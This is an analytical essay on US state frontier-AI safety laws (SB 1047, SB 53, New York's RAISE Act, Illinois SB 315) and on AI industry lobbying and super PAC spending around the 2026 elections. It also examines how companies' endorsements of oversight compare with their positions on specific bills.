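### The RAISE Act before and after the signature

New York's legislature had passed a stronger bill that June. Its sponsors, Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores, had kept SB 1047's central prohibition, which barred large developers from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This test is closer to ordinary negligence than to "strict liability", the label the Future of Privacy Forum gives the clause. Under the bill, a developer counted as responsible for harm that someone else caused with its model only if the misuse was a foreseeable and probable consequence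 of the developer's conduct, that conduct was a substantial factor in the harm, and a different design, better security or safety protocols could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm.

Governor Kathy Hochul first proposed replacing almost all of New York's RAISE Act with text modelled on California's SB 53. Legislators resisted, and the two sides agreed to use the Californian law as a base. The final law dropped the prohibition on deployment, cut the maximum fines by 90%, and replaced the test of how much a company had spent on computing with a revenue test. Legislators kept the 72-hour deadline and the requirement to describe safety measures "in detail", and the final law added a dedicated office to receive reports.

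| | SB 1047, as passed in August 2024 (vetoed) | SB 53, as signed | RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Models above 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing | Models above 10^26 operations; most duties only if revenue exceeds $500 million | Developers of frontier models that spent over $100 million on computing | As SB 53 |
| Testing | Assess before use or release; keep repeatable test records | Publish summaries of the company's own risk assessments | Safety protocol with testing procedures | As SB 53, with the framework "in detail" |
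| Bar on risky releases | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Liability | Attorney general can seek damages and fines | Fines for missing or false disclosures and broken frameworks | Fines, including for a prohibited deployment | Similar to SB 53 |
| Outside audits | Yearly from 2026 | None | None | None |
| Incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | 10% of the model's computing cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

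The fines in SB 1047 and the June version of the RAISE Act look different but start from the same place. For the cheapest model that SB 1047 covered, with $100 million in computing, the limits would have been

0.10 × $100 million = $10 million for a first violation, and
0.30 × $100 million = $30 million for a later one.

New York fixed those amounts, while California's would have risen with the developer's spending on computing. A developer that spent $1 billion on computing would have faced up to $100 million for a first violation, a hundred times the limit in SB 53. For a company at the $500 million revenue threshold, SB 53's maximum penalty per violation is 0.2% of annual revenue, and the share is smaller for companies with more revenue. This is hard to reconcile with Newsom's call for "severe consequences."

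### How governors got these changes

A governor's bargaining power starts with the threat of a veto. California's legislature can override a veto only with a two-thirds vote in each chamber (27 of 40 senators and 54 of 80 Assembly members). SB 1047 had enough support in the Senate but was six votes short in the Assembly. A sponsor without those votes has to write a bill the governor will sign. After Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Wiener built his next bill around the report that Newsom had commissioned.

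The legislative calendar adds to governors' power over bills. California's two chambers took their final votes on SB 1047 on August 28 and 29, at the end of the two-year session, and the bill reached Newsom on September 9, according to LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024). By the time he vetoed it, the legislature had adjourned and could not send him a revised version until the following year. The gap was longer in New York, where the legislature passed the RAISE Act in June and Hochul had until about the end of December to act. If she had done nothing, the bill would have died by pocket veto.

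Waiting also changed what Hochul could ask for. When New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, no state had a frontier AI law. Three months later California had one, and Hochul could point to a weaker text that another large Democratic state had already adopted. Matching it offered companies one set of rules instead of two, which was a real benefit, but it also meant that California's law set the terms for New York's.

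The last step came in December 2025, when Governor Hochul signed the June text in exchange for legislators' promise to pass a chapter amendment replacing most of it. Legislators could have broken that promise in January, since the stronger text was already signed. But they would still have needed her signature on their other bills, and she would probably not have accepted such a promise again.

Signing a bill on the condition that it be amended is less transparent than vetoing it. Newsom published his objections to SB 1047, and anyone could check them against the text. Hochul and the legislators settled the RAISE Act's terms in private negotiations, after the public debate and recorded votes. Both chambers voted again on the amendment, but its terms had already been agreed. However, New York got a law in the same year, while California's veto left the state without one for twelve months.

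The clearest evidence that a governor can weaken a bill comes from New York, where the text changed after both chambers had approved it. The evidence from California is mixed. Legislators removed the audits from SB 53 before it reached Newsom, and the committee attributed the change to opponents' concerns, but legislators may also have expected another veto. Industry pressure and the governor's power are hard to separate here, since lobbying works better on a legislature that already fears a veto.

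### Illinois and the audit laws of 2026

Illinois's SB 315 shows that state legislation can also become stronger. The law, enacted in mid-2026, builds on those of California and New York, as KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) describes, and adds the yearly independent audits that California had dropped from SB 53. The audits begin in 2028, two years earlier than the dropped clause would have required.

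In September 2026 Newsom also signed two auditing bills, SB 813 and AB 1405. MLex's *California enacts AI bills setting new standards for third-party audits* (2026) describes them as the first state standards in the country for third-party audits and independent assessments of AI systems. Standards make audits more trustworthy, but they achieve little unless someone is required to hire an auditor. Illinois will require large frontier developers to do so. The two states' laws could reinforce each other if the same firms audit in both states and apply California's standards in Illinois.

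The earlier, narrower laws may have made it easier to require audits. Companies already had to publish a safety framework and follow it, so auditing their compliance was a modest next step. Advances in AI probably helped too, since CSIS links recent model capabilities to renewed attention to risk.

Illinois only partly reversed this pattern. SB 315 has the same maximum fines as the amended RAISE Act, and neither law bars developers from releasing a model that is too dangerous. SB 315's audits are also narrower than those in SB 1047. They mainly check compliance with rules on frameworks, whereas SB 1047's auditor would have checked whether the developer met its duty to take reasonable care.

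### Were the narrower laws better?

The argument for the narrower laws starts with how little anyone knows about controlling these models. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the Washington think tank AEI, argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, present SB 53 as a model for measures that generate evidence. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes disclosure as a way to gather the information that later policy will need.

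SB 1047 had weaknesses that this approach avoids. It gave courts four factors for deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care, including how its precautions compared with those of its competitors, but it set no measurable limit on risk. A cautious company might have held back a useful model because it could not tell what a judge would accept. The Future of Privacy Forum reports that critics also called the shutdown requirement technically infeasible and a barrier to open-source development. The final text partly addressed these objections by limiting the requirement to models the developer still controlled.

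Defenders of SB 1047 can reply that uncertainty is a reason for caution when mistakes could kill many people. Negligence law also applies general standards to new technologies without waiting for precise limits. And under SB 53, a company that publishes an alarming risk assessment can still release the model if doing so doesn't violate its own framework. The state would learn about the danger but could not use that law to stop the release.

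A further reply is that, even if legislators should collect evidence first, they removed many of the ways to collect it. Removing the ban on risky releases fits a strategy of disclosure, but removing audits does not, because outsiders use audits to find out whether the disclosures are true. Without the audits, SB 53 relied more on "trust" than "verify", according to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*. The state will also learn less because of the longer reporting deadline, the loss of repeatable test records and the exclusion of thefts that have not yet hurt anyone.

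I find this reply convincing for audits, and less so for the release ban.

An audit needs only a company's published promises and access to its records, whereas a release ban needs some agreed test of when a model is too dangerous, and in 2024 none existed.

California will publish its first summary of critical safety incidents in 2027. If it lists few incidents, the companies may have had few serious problems, or the law's definition may have left out most near misses.

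## Lobbying and election spending by AI companies and investors

AI companies and their investors try to influence legislation by lobbying officials and by funding campaigns for or against legislative candidates. Both kinds of spending rose quickly in 2025 and 2026, while many proposals for binding oversight stalled or were scaled back. Some of the evidence, including the results of the November 2026 elections, suggests that the spending did not cause these setbacks.

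### Why a small group can defeat a large majority

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson gave the standard explanation of why a small group whose members each have a lot at stake organises more easily than a large group whose members each have a little at stake. In the large group, everyone benefits whether or not they helped, so most people leave the work to others. A rule for frontier developers puts its costs on a few companies and spreads its benefits over the whole population.

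Suppose a safety rule would cost five AI companies $40 million a year each, and would be worth $2 a year to each of 250 million adults. The rule is a good one, with benefits of $500 million and costs of $200 million. Now suppose a $5 million lobbying campaign would lower its chance of passing by 20 percentage points. In the first year alone, the campaign's expected value to a single company is

0.20 × $40 million = $8 million.

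One company would therefore pay for the whole campaign even if the other four contributed nothing. The public could match that spending with two cents from each adult, but someone would have to collect the money, and nobody has much reason to contribute time or money to a rule worth $2 to them. Organising support for real AI safety rules is even harder because their main benefit is a lower chance of a disaster, and people don't notice when a disaster is avoided.

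The threat of hostile advertising can defeat a popular bill if few of its supporters would change their vote over it. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* cites polling in which 84% of New Yorkers supported the state's frontier AI bill, but such a poll does not measure how much supporters care. If 84,000 of a district's 100,000 voters support a bill, but only 1% of those supporters would change their vote over it, a legislator gains 840 votes by supporting it. A legislator who expects to lose 2,000 votes to hostile advertising as a result does better by opposing the bill.

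Voters seem to care about AI when it affects them directly. A Gallup poll cited in Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) found that 70% of Americans oppose building AI data centres in their area, mostly because of the environment and quality of life. The poll is weak evidence of demand for frontier oversight, since people can oppose a local data centre without wanting developers to be required to publish safety frameworks.

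The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often want regulation and shape it for their own benefit. A licensing rule, for example, can protect established firms by making it expensive to start new ones. Regulatory capture means steering regulation toward the interests of the regulated industry or another special interest. It can lead to no rule, a weak rule, or a strict rule that mainly hurts competitors. Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, goes further, arguing that the largest AI companies don't need to capture the regulations because they are the ones writing them.

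Olson's theory fits AI imperfectly because some supporters of oversight are also few, rich and strongly motivated. Anthropic and its chief executive have put millions of dollars into groups that favour stricter rules, so part of the fight is between two concentrated interests.

### How companies influence policy

For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how industry influences American policy on general-purpose AI. The table lists the six channels of influence the experts mentioned most often.

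| Channel | What it involves | Interviews (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Influencing which problems and solutions officials consider | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying and other direct attempts to persuade officials | 13 |
| Academic capture | Influencing research, for example by funding it | 10 |
| Information management | Influencing what information reaches officials | 9 |
| Cultural capture through status | Officials deferring to people or companies with high prestige | 7 |
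| Media capture | Influencing news coverage | 7 |

The experts worried mainly that regulatory capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that overemphasized some goals. The counts reflect how many interviews mentioned each channel, not how effective it is. The sample is small, and the interviews predate the AI industry's own super PACs. Still, the most common answer was agenda-setting, much of which does not appear in lobbying disclosures.

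Companies also know more about their models than officials do. They could use this advantage in rulemaking, where agencies must consider public comments before issuing a final rule. Scholars call it "information capture" when well-resourced participants gain control over a decision through the volume and complexity of the information they submit.

In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) compared the sources that companies cited in comments on federal AI policy with those cited by trade groups, universities, civil society organisations, governments and individuals. They collected 13,698 comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information from 10 agencies. Removing attachments shorter than two pages, mass mailings and unusable files left 2,664 comments. They then used a language model to extract the sources cited in each one.

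Tran and colleagues found that businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters in comments of the same length. Universities, governments and civil society groups cited significantly more research and legal sources. Every group cited its own work, but a few organisations accounted for more than half of these self-citations. The researchers conclude that there is little support for the idea that public comments alone are a means of information capture.

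The study measures what commenters send to agencies, not how agencies respond. A company can cite little research and still get its way if officials give its opinion more weight. Some earlier work that Tran and colleagues review found that businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules. However, another study they cite, of 854 federal rules, found that about two-thirds of agencies' citations to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments from well-resourced groups to reject them. Tran and colleagues' sample also leaves out most ordinary people, since individuals wrote about 80% of the short comments that the researchers removed.

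### What the companies spend on lobbying

Federal law requires organisations that lobby Congress or the executive branch to report what they spend. The table shows spending from April to June 2026, taken from Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026). Issue One campaigns against the influence of money in politics, but the figures come from the companies' own filings.

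| Company | Federal lobbying, April–June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Meta | Nearly $6 million |
| Alphabet (Google) | $5.3 million |
| Microsoft | About $3 million |
| Anthropic | $1.97 million |
| Nvidia | $1.25 million |
| OpenAI | $1.2 million |

These six companies paid 324 lobbyists that quarter, 111 of whom worked for Alphabet. Four years earlier, Anthropic, Nvidia and OpenAI had no federal lobbyists. A wider group of 11 companies and their main trade associations spent $41.8 million in the first half of 2026, 10% more than a year earlier.

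Anthropic spent more on lobbying than OpenAI in each of the first two quarters of 2026. In the first quarter, Anthropic spent $1.6 million, OpenAI $1 million and Meta $7.1 million, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). By the end of June, Anthropic had spent more on lobbying in 2026 than in all of 2025.

Meta again spent the most on lobbying among the large technology companies from July to September, at $5.9 million, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million that quarter, up 23% from the previous one, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*. That growth rate implies about $6.1 million for the second quarter, but Issue One's figures for the same three companies total $4.4 million. The two groups evidently count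 spending differently, so combining their figures into one series would be a mistake.

AI-related work accounts for a small share of federal lobbying spending. Lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026). That is about 2.4% of the $5.33 billion in total federal lobbying that year recorded in LegiList's *Federal Lobbying Disclosure Data*.

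The totals are also a poor measure of opposition to oversight, because they cover everything a company lobbies about. Anthropic's lobbyists worked on export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards, among other issues, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Meta also had a large stake in a bill on children's online safety. A company also reports its spending the same way whether it lobbies for a stricter bill or against it.

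Some influence doesn't appear in the filings. Issue One notes that President Trump's administration gave advisory roles to Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Andreessen is also one of the largest donors to the industry's main super PAC.

### The campaign against the RAISE Act

Lobbying on a single bill is unusually well documented in New York. Transformer found in state records that in 2025 the American Innovators Network, an industry group backed by Andreessen Horowitz, signed contracts worth more than $250,000 with firms to lobby in Albany and across the state. One of the firms, J Strategies, offered "hyperlocal activation services", which included recruiting people to "champion responsible AI" and organising online petitions and community outreach.

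The network also spent more than $100,000 on digital advertising against the RAISE Act and other New York bills after the start of June. Almost $60,000 of this went to Google advertisements about the RAISE Act, which appeared more than six million times. Facebook advertisements appeared around two million times. The network used some of them to argue that the bill was bad for startups and to give readers a form letter to send to the governor's office. The legislature passed the bill in June, which left Governor Kathy Hochul as the person who could still stop or change it.

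The trade associations NetChoice and Chamber of Progress joined in and asked Hochul to veto the bill, saying it would stifle innovation and do little good. Andrew Gounardes, the bill's Senate sponsor, said he had not seen such intense lobbying since social media companies fought one of his earlier bills. He won that earlier fight despite the lobbying.

Assemblymember Alex Bores, the other sponsor, said he had sent drafts to the leading AI companies before introducing the bill, and that some gave "very substantive engagement". He said venture capital groups in California declined to suggest changes and then spent money to kill the bill. His account is one-sided, and the American Innovators Network did not respond to Transformer's requests for comment. Companies that comment on a draft can improve it, as happened with parts of SB 1047, while a campaign for a veto gives sponsors less they can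 use to improve the bill.

Hochul signed the RAISE Act only after legislators agreed to weaken it. They cut the largest possible fine for a first violation by $9 million, about 25 times the American Innovators Network's documented spending, so the network's campaign would have been worth the money to the industry if it had even a modest effect. It is less clear whether the campaign had any effect, because California's weaker law also gave Hochul a reason to ask for changes.

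### How super PACs influence legislators they never target

A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. Its spending can help elect allies, but it may have a larger effect on legislators it never targets. They see a colleague lose after supporting a bill and decide not to take the same risk.

A simple calculation shows how far a threat can reach. Suppose a legislator thinks there is a 5% chance that supporting an AI bill will make them a target, and that being a target would raise their chance of losing by 30 percentage points. Supporting the bill then costs them

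0.05 × 0.30 = 0.015,

or 1.5 percentage points of their chance of re-election. That may be enough to put someone off a bill that few voters would reward them for. If 200 legislators reason this way, the super PAC influences all 200 but has to pay for only about ten campaigns.

The threat is most credible in House primaries. According to Axios' *How AI, crypto and AIPAC are ending political careers* (2026), only the parties' main super PACs can match this level of spending, and they rarely spend much in primaries because they save their money for the general election. A member from a safe district, whose only real risk is a primary, may therefore have nobody to pay for a defence.

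The AI industry copied this approach from the cryptocurrency industry. The crypto super PAC Fairshake and its affiliates spent heavily in 2024 to punish candidates who wanted stricter regulation and to help allies in both parties. Fairshake claimed credit when Senator Sherrod Brown, an Ohio Democrat and critic of the industry, lost his seat that year. In 2025 Congress passed a law the industry had wanted on stablecoins, a type of cryptocurrency. This sequence made the strategy look effective, although President Trump and the Republican leaders of Congress also supported the law.

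### Leading the Future and Public First

Leading the Future, the largest AI super PAC network, started in August 2025. Its main donors include Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI. One of its two leaders, Josh Vlasto, had been Fairshake's chief spokesperson. The network had raised more than $50 million by the end of 2025, according to The Texas Tribune (2026), and its total later passed $140 million.

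The network's stated aim is to oppose policies that "stifle innovation" or help China lead in AI, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026). It wants one national approach to AI standards instead of separate state laws. In a statement quoted in Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026), its leaders said they backed candidates committed to a national framework that would create jobs and protect users. A company that operates in every state has a reasonable case for uniform rules, though it may also hope the national rules will be weaker.

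Leading the Future supports candidates from both parties through separate committees, American Mission for Republican primaries and Think Big for Democratic ones. At the state level, it has also funded a committee supporting Byron Donalds, a Republican running for governor of Florida, where politicians were fighting over state AI rules.

Public First, a rival network founded by former members of Congress Brad Carson and Chris Stewart, supports stricter regulation. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave it $1 million. Anthropic gave millions of dollars to an associated nonprofit, Public First Action, on the condition that the nonprofit not spend the money on elections. This condition may have less effect than it seems to, because Anthropic's money can pay for the nonprofit's other work and leave it more of its remaining money to spend on elections.

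Campaign Legal Center, a group that favours stricter campaign finance rules, estimates that AI companies, executives and investors gave over $180 million to industry-affiliated political groups before the midterms. It presents this as one industry buying influence, but the total includes money from Anthropic, which funds the side that wants more regulation. Anthropic's funding also contradicts the head of another advocacy group, who told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation".

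### The primary in New York's 12th district

The most expensive contest between the two networks was the June 2026 Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan. Alex Bores ran for the seat a year after the state legislature passed his RAISE Act. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), an Intercept analysis of federal election records, found that the two networks spent $21.3 million supporting or opposing Bores, or 42% of the $50.7 million they spent on all congressional primaries that year.

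Leading the Future spent about $8 million of this to defeat Bores, and no more than about $1.4 million on any other congressional candidate. Bores was an obvious target for a network that wanted to discourage other legislators, because he had written one of the country's first frontier AI laws and was trying to bring the issue to Congress.

Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who won with 39% of the vote, although more AI money supported Bores than opposed him by both Fortune's and The Intercept's counts. Fortune (2026) puts the total at $27 million, with $19 million from groups in favour of AI safety and $8 million from Leading the Future. Fortune's total may be higher than The Intercept's because it seems to include groups outside the two networks.

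The result therefore does not show that the industry's money defeated Bores. The attacks may have hurt him, the $19 million may have made him look like one company's candidate, or he may have been less popular than Lasher. In his victory speech, Lasher promised the two AI companies that he would not be "taking my cues from either of you".

The campaign could still deter other legislators, who may remember only that Bores wrote an AI law, faced millions of dollars in attacks and lost. But they may also have noticed that he became nationally known and attracted even more money in support. Bores said the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI", according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) similarly reports that the industry's spending had made AI a more visible issue for voters, and that candidates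 who wanted AI safety regulation were "far from silenced".

### The general election

The AI networks became much more cautious after the primaries. Sledge combined election records with independent ratings of each race and found that only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election by October 26, mostly in safe seats, compared with about $27 million on primaries. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the same analysis, Leading the Future still had $34 million in cash.

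Campaign finance experts and industry observers told The Intercept that the networks had realised how unpopular AI had become. Rick Claypool of the watchdog Public Citizen said the companies had underestimated how much people disliked data centres. This explanation is plausible, but a group that wants allies in the next Congress also has reason to support candidates who are certain to win.

The Intercept found that Leading the Future had sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, Bot Mutiny reports. Such payments can hide who finally receives the money. Campaign Legal Center had complained to the Federal Election Commission in May that the practice broke disclosure rules.

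*How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that Democrats won control of Congress in November and that the industry's super PACs struggled to turn their spending into victories. The super PACs lost their biggest bet of the general election, in South Carolina, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry’s anti-regulatory efforts". Stan adds that most Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost. This presumably refers to contested races, since the candidates the super PACs backed in safe seats won.

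The best available count of election spending combines AI with cryptocurrency. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that the two industries' super PACs spent $250 million on the midterms and that their side lost nine of the first twelve competitive races called. They spent $74.7 million on the losing side of those races and $28.3 million on the winning side. Most of the $74.7 million came from the crypto industry, which spent $64 million trying to keep Sherrod Brown from returning to the Senate, but Brown won.

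These results are weak evidence of a voter revolt against AI. Republicans did badly across the country, so a super PAC that backed Republicans in close races would probably have lost many of them whatever its industry. Chow reports that voters' anger over data centres helped Democrats, but voters who oppose a local data centre do not necessarily want outside audits of frontier models.

### Does the money change outcomes?

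Win rates are a bad way to measure a super PAC's influence. By the summer, 25 of Leading the Future's 28 endorsed candidates had won their primaries, one had lost and two had yet to compete, according to an article published by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. Public First had lost only one of its 11 races, the Bores race. If both sides win nearly all their races, they are probably choosing candidates who would have won anyway.

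The crypto industry's super PAC network, Fairshake, said it had backed winners in 86 of 93 races in 2026. According to White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the clear or likely favourite, but only 10 of 18 competitive races (56%). About half of its $154.5 million supported candidates who lost. White argues that these losses have weakened the super PACs' influence in Congress, much of which depends on lawmakers' fear of them.

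Donors tend to choose politicians who already agree with them. Leading the Future spent about $259,000 supporting Jay Obernolte, the California Republican whose first version of the FRONTIER Act would have overridden state AI laws. The group may have backed him because he already supported a national standard, so the spending does not prove that the money bought the bill.

*Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner and colleagues, 2009) followed 98 policy issues in Washington and found that about 60% of lobbying campaigns failed to change policy. Differences in resources explained less than 5% of the variation in whether campaigns succeeded. One reason is that wealthy interests often oppose each other, as Anthropic and the president of OpenAI did in New York. The study also found a strong bias in favour of existing policy, which helps AI companies that want no new laws because they need to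 block a bill at only one stage.

Money seems to be better at buying access than votes. *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Kalla and Broockman, 2016) reports an experiment in which a political group asked 191 congressional offices for a meeting. The researchers randomly chose which offices would learn that the attendees were donors. Members of Congress and senior staff were available three to four times as often when they knew this. Access doesn't guarantee a result, but it gives a company more chances to influence a bill while legislators are still drafting it.

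The fate of AI bills since the spending began is broadly consistent with this research. Congress has passed no law on frontier developers, which suits companies that oppose regulation. But the super PAC Leading the Future hasn't obtained the national framework it campaigns for either, and states have passed laws despite its efforts. California enacted SB 53 a month after the group started, New York followed with a weakened RAISE Act, and Illinois added a requirement for yearly outside audits in 2026. By December, the leading proposals in Congress were stricter than those from the summer.

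The industry's clearest successes were changes to the text of bills, such as when legislators responded to opponents' concerns by removing audits from SB 53. Lobbying for such changes cost far less than an election campaign. The American Innovators Network's documented spending in New York was about 4% of what Leading the Future spent against Bores. Its side got most of what it wanted from the final text, though the spending may not have been the reason.

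Deterrence is much harder to measure. A legislator who decides against sponsoring a bill leaves no record and has little reason to admit to fearing a super PAC. Election results can show that super PACs were bad at picking winners in close races, but not how many bills their spending prevented. A better test will come in 2027, when legislators who saw both Bores's defeat and the November results decide which bills to sponsor.

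### Would a strong regulator be captured too?

Dean Ball, a policy analyst, argues in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that a strong central AI regulator would itself be vulnerable to capture. Some people who worry about industry influence conclude instead that the government needs a powerful AI agency.

Stigler's theory implies that the more an agency can do for a company or its rivals, the more it is worth paying to influence. An agency that decides which models may go on sale could protect the largest developers by setting requirements that only they can afford. Other interests could also capture it. For example, a profession that feared competition from AI could press the agency to delay useful models in the name of safety. AI increases the danger because, as Tran and colleagues note, regulators depend on technical expertise that the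 regulated firms are often best placed to provide.

Ball proposes that government authorise and oversee private bodies that certify developers. Certification would be voluntary and would protect developers from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Competition among several bodies could make it harder for any single interest to control the rules, and a body with poor methods would not bind the whole industry.

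However, private certifiers are also vulnerable to capture. If developers choose and pay their certifier, a lenient one will attract more customers. The government could withdraw authorisation from lenient certifiers, but then companies would have a reason to lobby the officials who make that decision. Ball's proposal would also give companies legal protection they value, so they would want to weaken the conditions for getting it.

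Leaving the decision with the legislature does not avoid capture either. The experts Wei and colleagues interviewed worried mainly about influence that leads to weak rules or none, and companies can achieve that even when there is no agency to capture. The risk that companies may come to influence a regulator is therefore best weighed against their existing lobbying of the legislature.

The danger also depends on which powers an agency has. An agency that collects incident reports and publishes its findings has little to offer a company that wants to keep out competitors, but a licensing agency has much more. Ball's argument is therefore strongest against proposals such as the MONITOR Act, which would require approval before release, and weakest against disclosure and audits. Legislators can also reduce the risk by writing safeguards into a law, as Illinois did when it barred auditors from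 having a financial interest in the companies they audit.

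## Companies that endorse oversight and oppose particular bills

Frontier AI developers rarely argue against oversight in general. Most have called for government rules at some point, yet several have opposed bills that would have created them. A company might do this because it wants a better law or because it wants no law. The motive matters to a bill's sponsor because amendments can win over a company with a sincere objection, while a company that wants no law will take the concessions and still oppose the bill.

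### What the companies have asked for

In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee that he would create an agency to grant and revoke licences for AI development above a certain level of capability. He also recommended safety standards and independent audits. Microsoft proposed licensing the same month. According to The Decoder, Altman and two OpenAI co-founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, wrote that the public should decide the limits and goals of superintelligence democratically, but that regulators should not apply similar standards to much weaker technology.

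That September, Senator Chuck Schumer asked a room of technology executives whether the government needed to play a role in regulating AI. By his account, everyone raised a hand. His guests included Altman, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sundar Pichai of Google, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Elon Musk of xAI.

OpenAI had dropped its support for licensing by May 2025, when Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous. By September 2026 the company wanted binding rules again. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, OpenAI's statement of its new position, Lehane (2026) called for "mandatory, capability-based" national regulation and urged Congress to act before it adjourned.

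Altman and Brockman went further on November 30 in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Before passing each limit, a company would have to show that its safeguards were good enough. They suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

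### Positions on the actual bills

The table compares these general statements with each company's actions on specific bills. A dash means the company has no known public position, which does not imply neutrality because a company can lobby privately.

| Company | General statement | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) | RAISE Act (2025) | 2026 bills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Wants mandatory national rules | Opposed; rules should be federal | Opposed at first; now supports | Now supports | Backed Illinois SB 3444 and SB 315; wants a federal law |
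| Anthropic | Wants Congress to adopt its own framework | "Support if amended", then cautious approval | Supported | Criticised definitions and fines; welcomed the signed law | Opposed SB 3444; circulated a federal draft |
| Google | Agreed in 2023 that government has a role | "Oppose unless amended" | Trade group: "oppose unless amended" | Trade groups opposed | – |
| Meta | Same | "Concerns" | Mild praise after passage; trade group: "oppose unless amended" | Trade groups opposed | – |
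| Microsoft | Proposed licensing in 2023 | – | – | Trade group opposed | – |
| xAI | Agreed in 2023 that government has a role | Musk supported | – | – | – |

Musk's support for SB 1047 is the clearest exception to the pattern. He said that California should probably pass the bill, even though it would have applied to his company if the company trained a large enough model.

In a rare public split between developers, OpenAI backed Illinois bill SB 3444 and Anthropic opposed it (Fortune, 2026). Under the bill, developers that met its conditions would not be liable for the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or for more than $1 billion in property damage, even if their AI helped someone make a biological or nuclear weapon. An OpenAI spokesperson told PPC Land that the company supported approaches like this because they reduced the risk of serious harm while still letting people and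 businesses use the technology.

### Three motives behind the same record

A company may praise oversight but oppose a bill because it wants a rule that also binds its competitors. It may want to avoid the cost of complying with any rule, and praise oversight because doing so commits it to nothing. Or it may think that the particular bill is bad.

Readers cannot tell these motives apart from the public record alone. Suppose a hypothetical state bill would cost each of three companies $40 million a year to comply with, contains a vague duty, and exempts some of their rivals.

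Company A thinks the law would earn it $60 million in public trust, but expects to lose $50 million in sales to the exempt rivals. Company B thinks the law would earn it only $10 million in trust, and has no other worries. Company C expects the same $60 million in trust as A, but also $50 million in legal costs over the vague duty. In millions of dollars, the bill is worth

A: 60 − 40 − 50 = −30
B: 10 − 40 = −30
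C: 60 − 40 − 50 = −30

The bill would cost each of the three companies $30 million, so they all oppose it. If a speech in favour of oversight earns each of them $5 million in goodwill without committing them to anything, they will all give that speech too. Their positions will differ only if the sponsor changes the bill's text.

| Company | Bill as written | Rivals included, duty still vague | Duty made clear, rivals still exempt |
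|---|---|---|---|
| A, wants a common rule | −30 | +20 | −30 |
| B, wants to avoid the cost | −30 | −30 | −30 |
| C, dislikes the text | −30 | −30 | +20 |

This suggests testing whether a company supports a bill once legislators have revised it to meet the company's stated objection. A and C would support it, but B would look for a new objection.

The test has limits, because a company can choose an objection that the legislators considering the bill have no power to meet. It can also announce its support after the bill has become law, when doing so carries no risk, or support a bill so weak that the company would have to change almost nothing to comply. Support is therefore most informative when it is public, comes while the bill could still fail, and is for a text that would make the company do something new.

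### Applying the test

SB 1047 offered an unusually clear test of whether Anthropic would support a bill once its objections were met. In July 2024 the company offered its support if legislators dropped the proposed Frontier Model Division and the rules on pricing, and limited the state's power to punish companies before any harm had occurred. The August amendments made most of these changes. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, then wrote to Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but that the company was not certain and still found parts of it concerning. Anthropic only partly passed the test, because Senator Wiener, the bill's sponsor, made large concessions and got a favourable letter instead of the support on offer. A company that thought the bill only slightly better than nothing might reasonably have held out for a better one, but Anthropic had already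 said which amendments would win its support.

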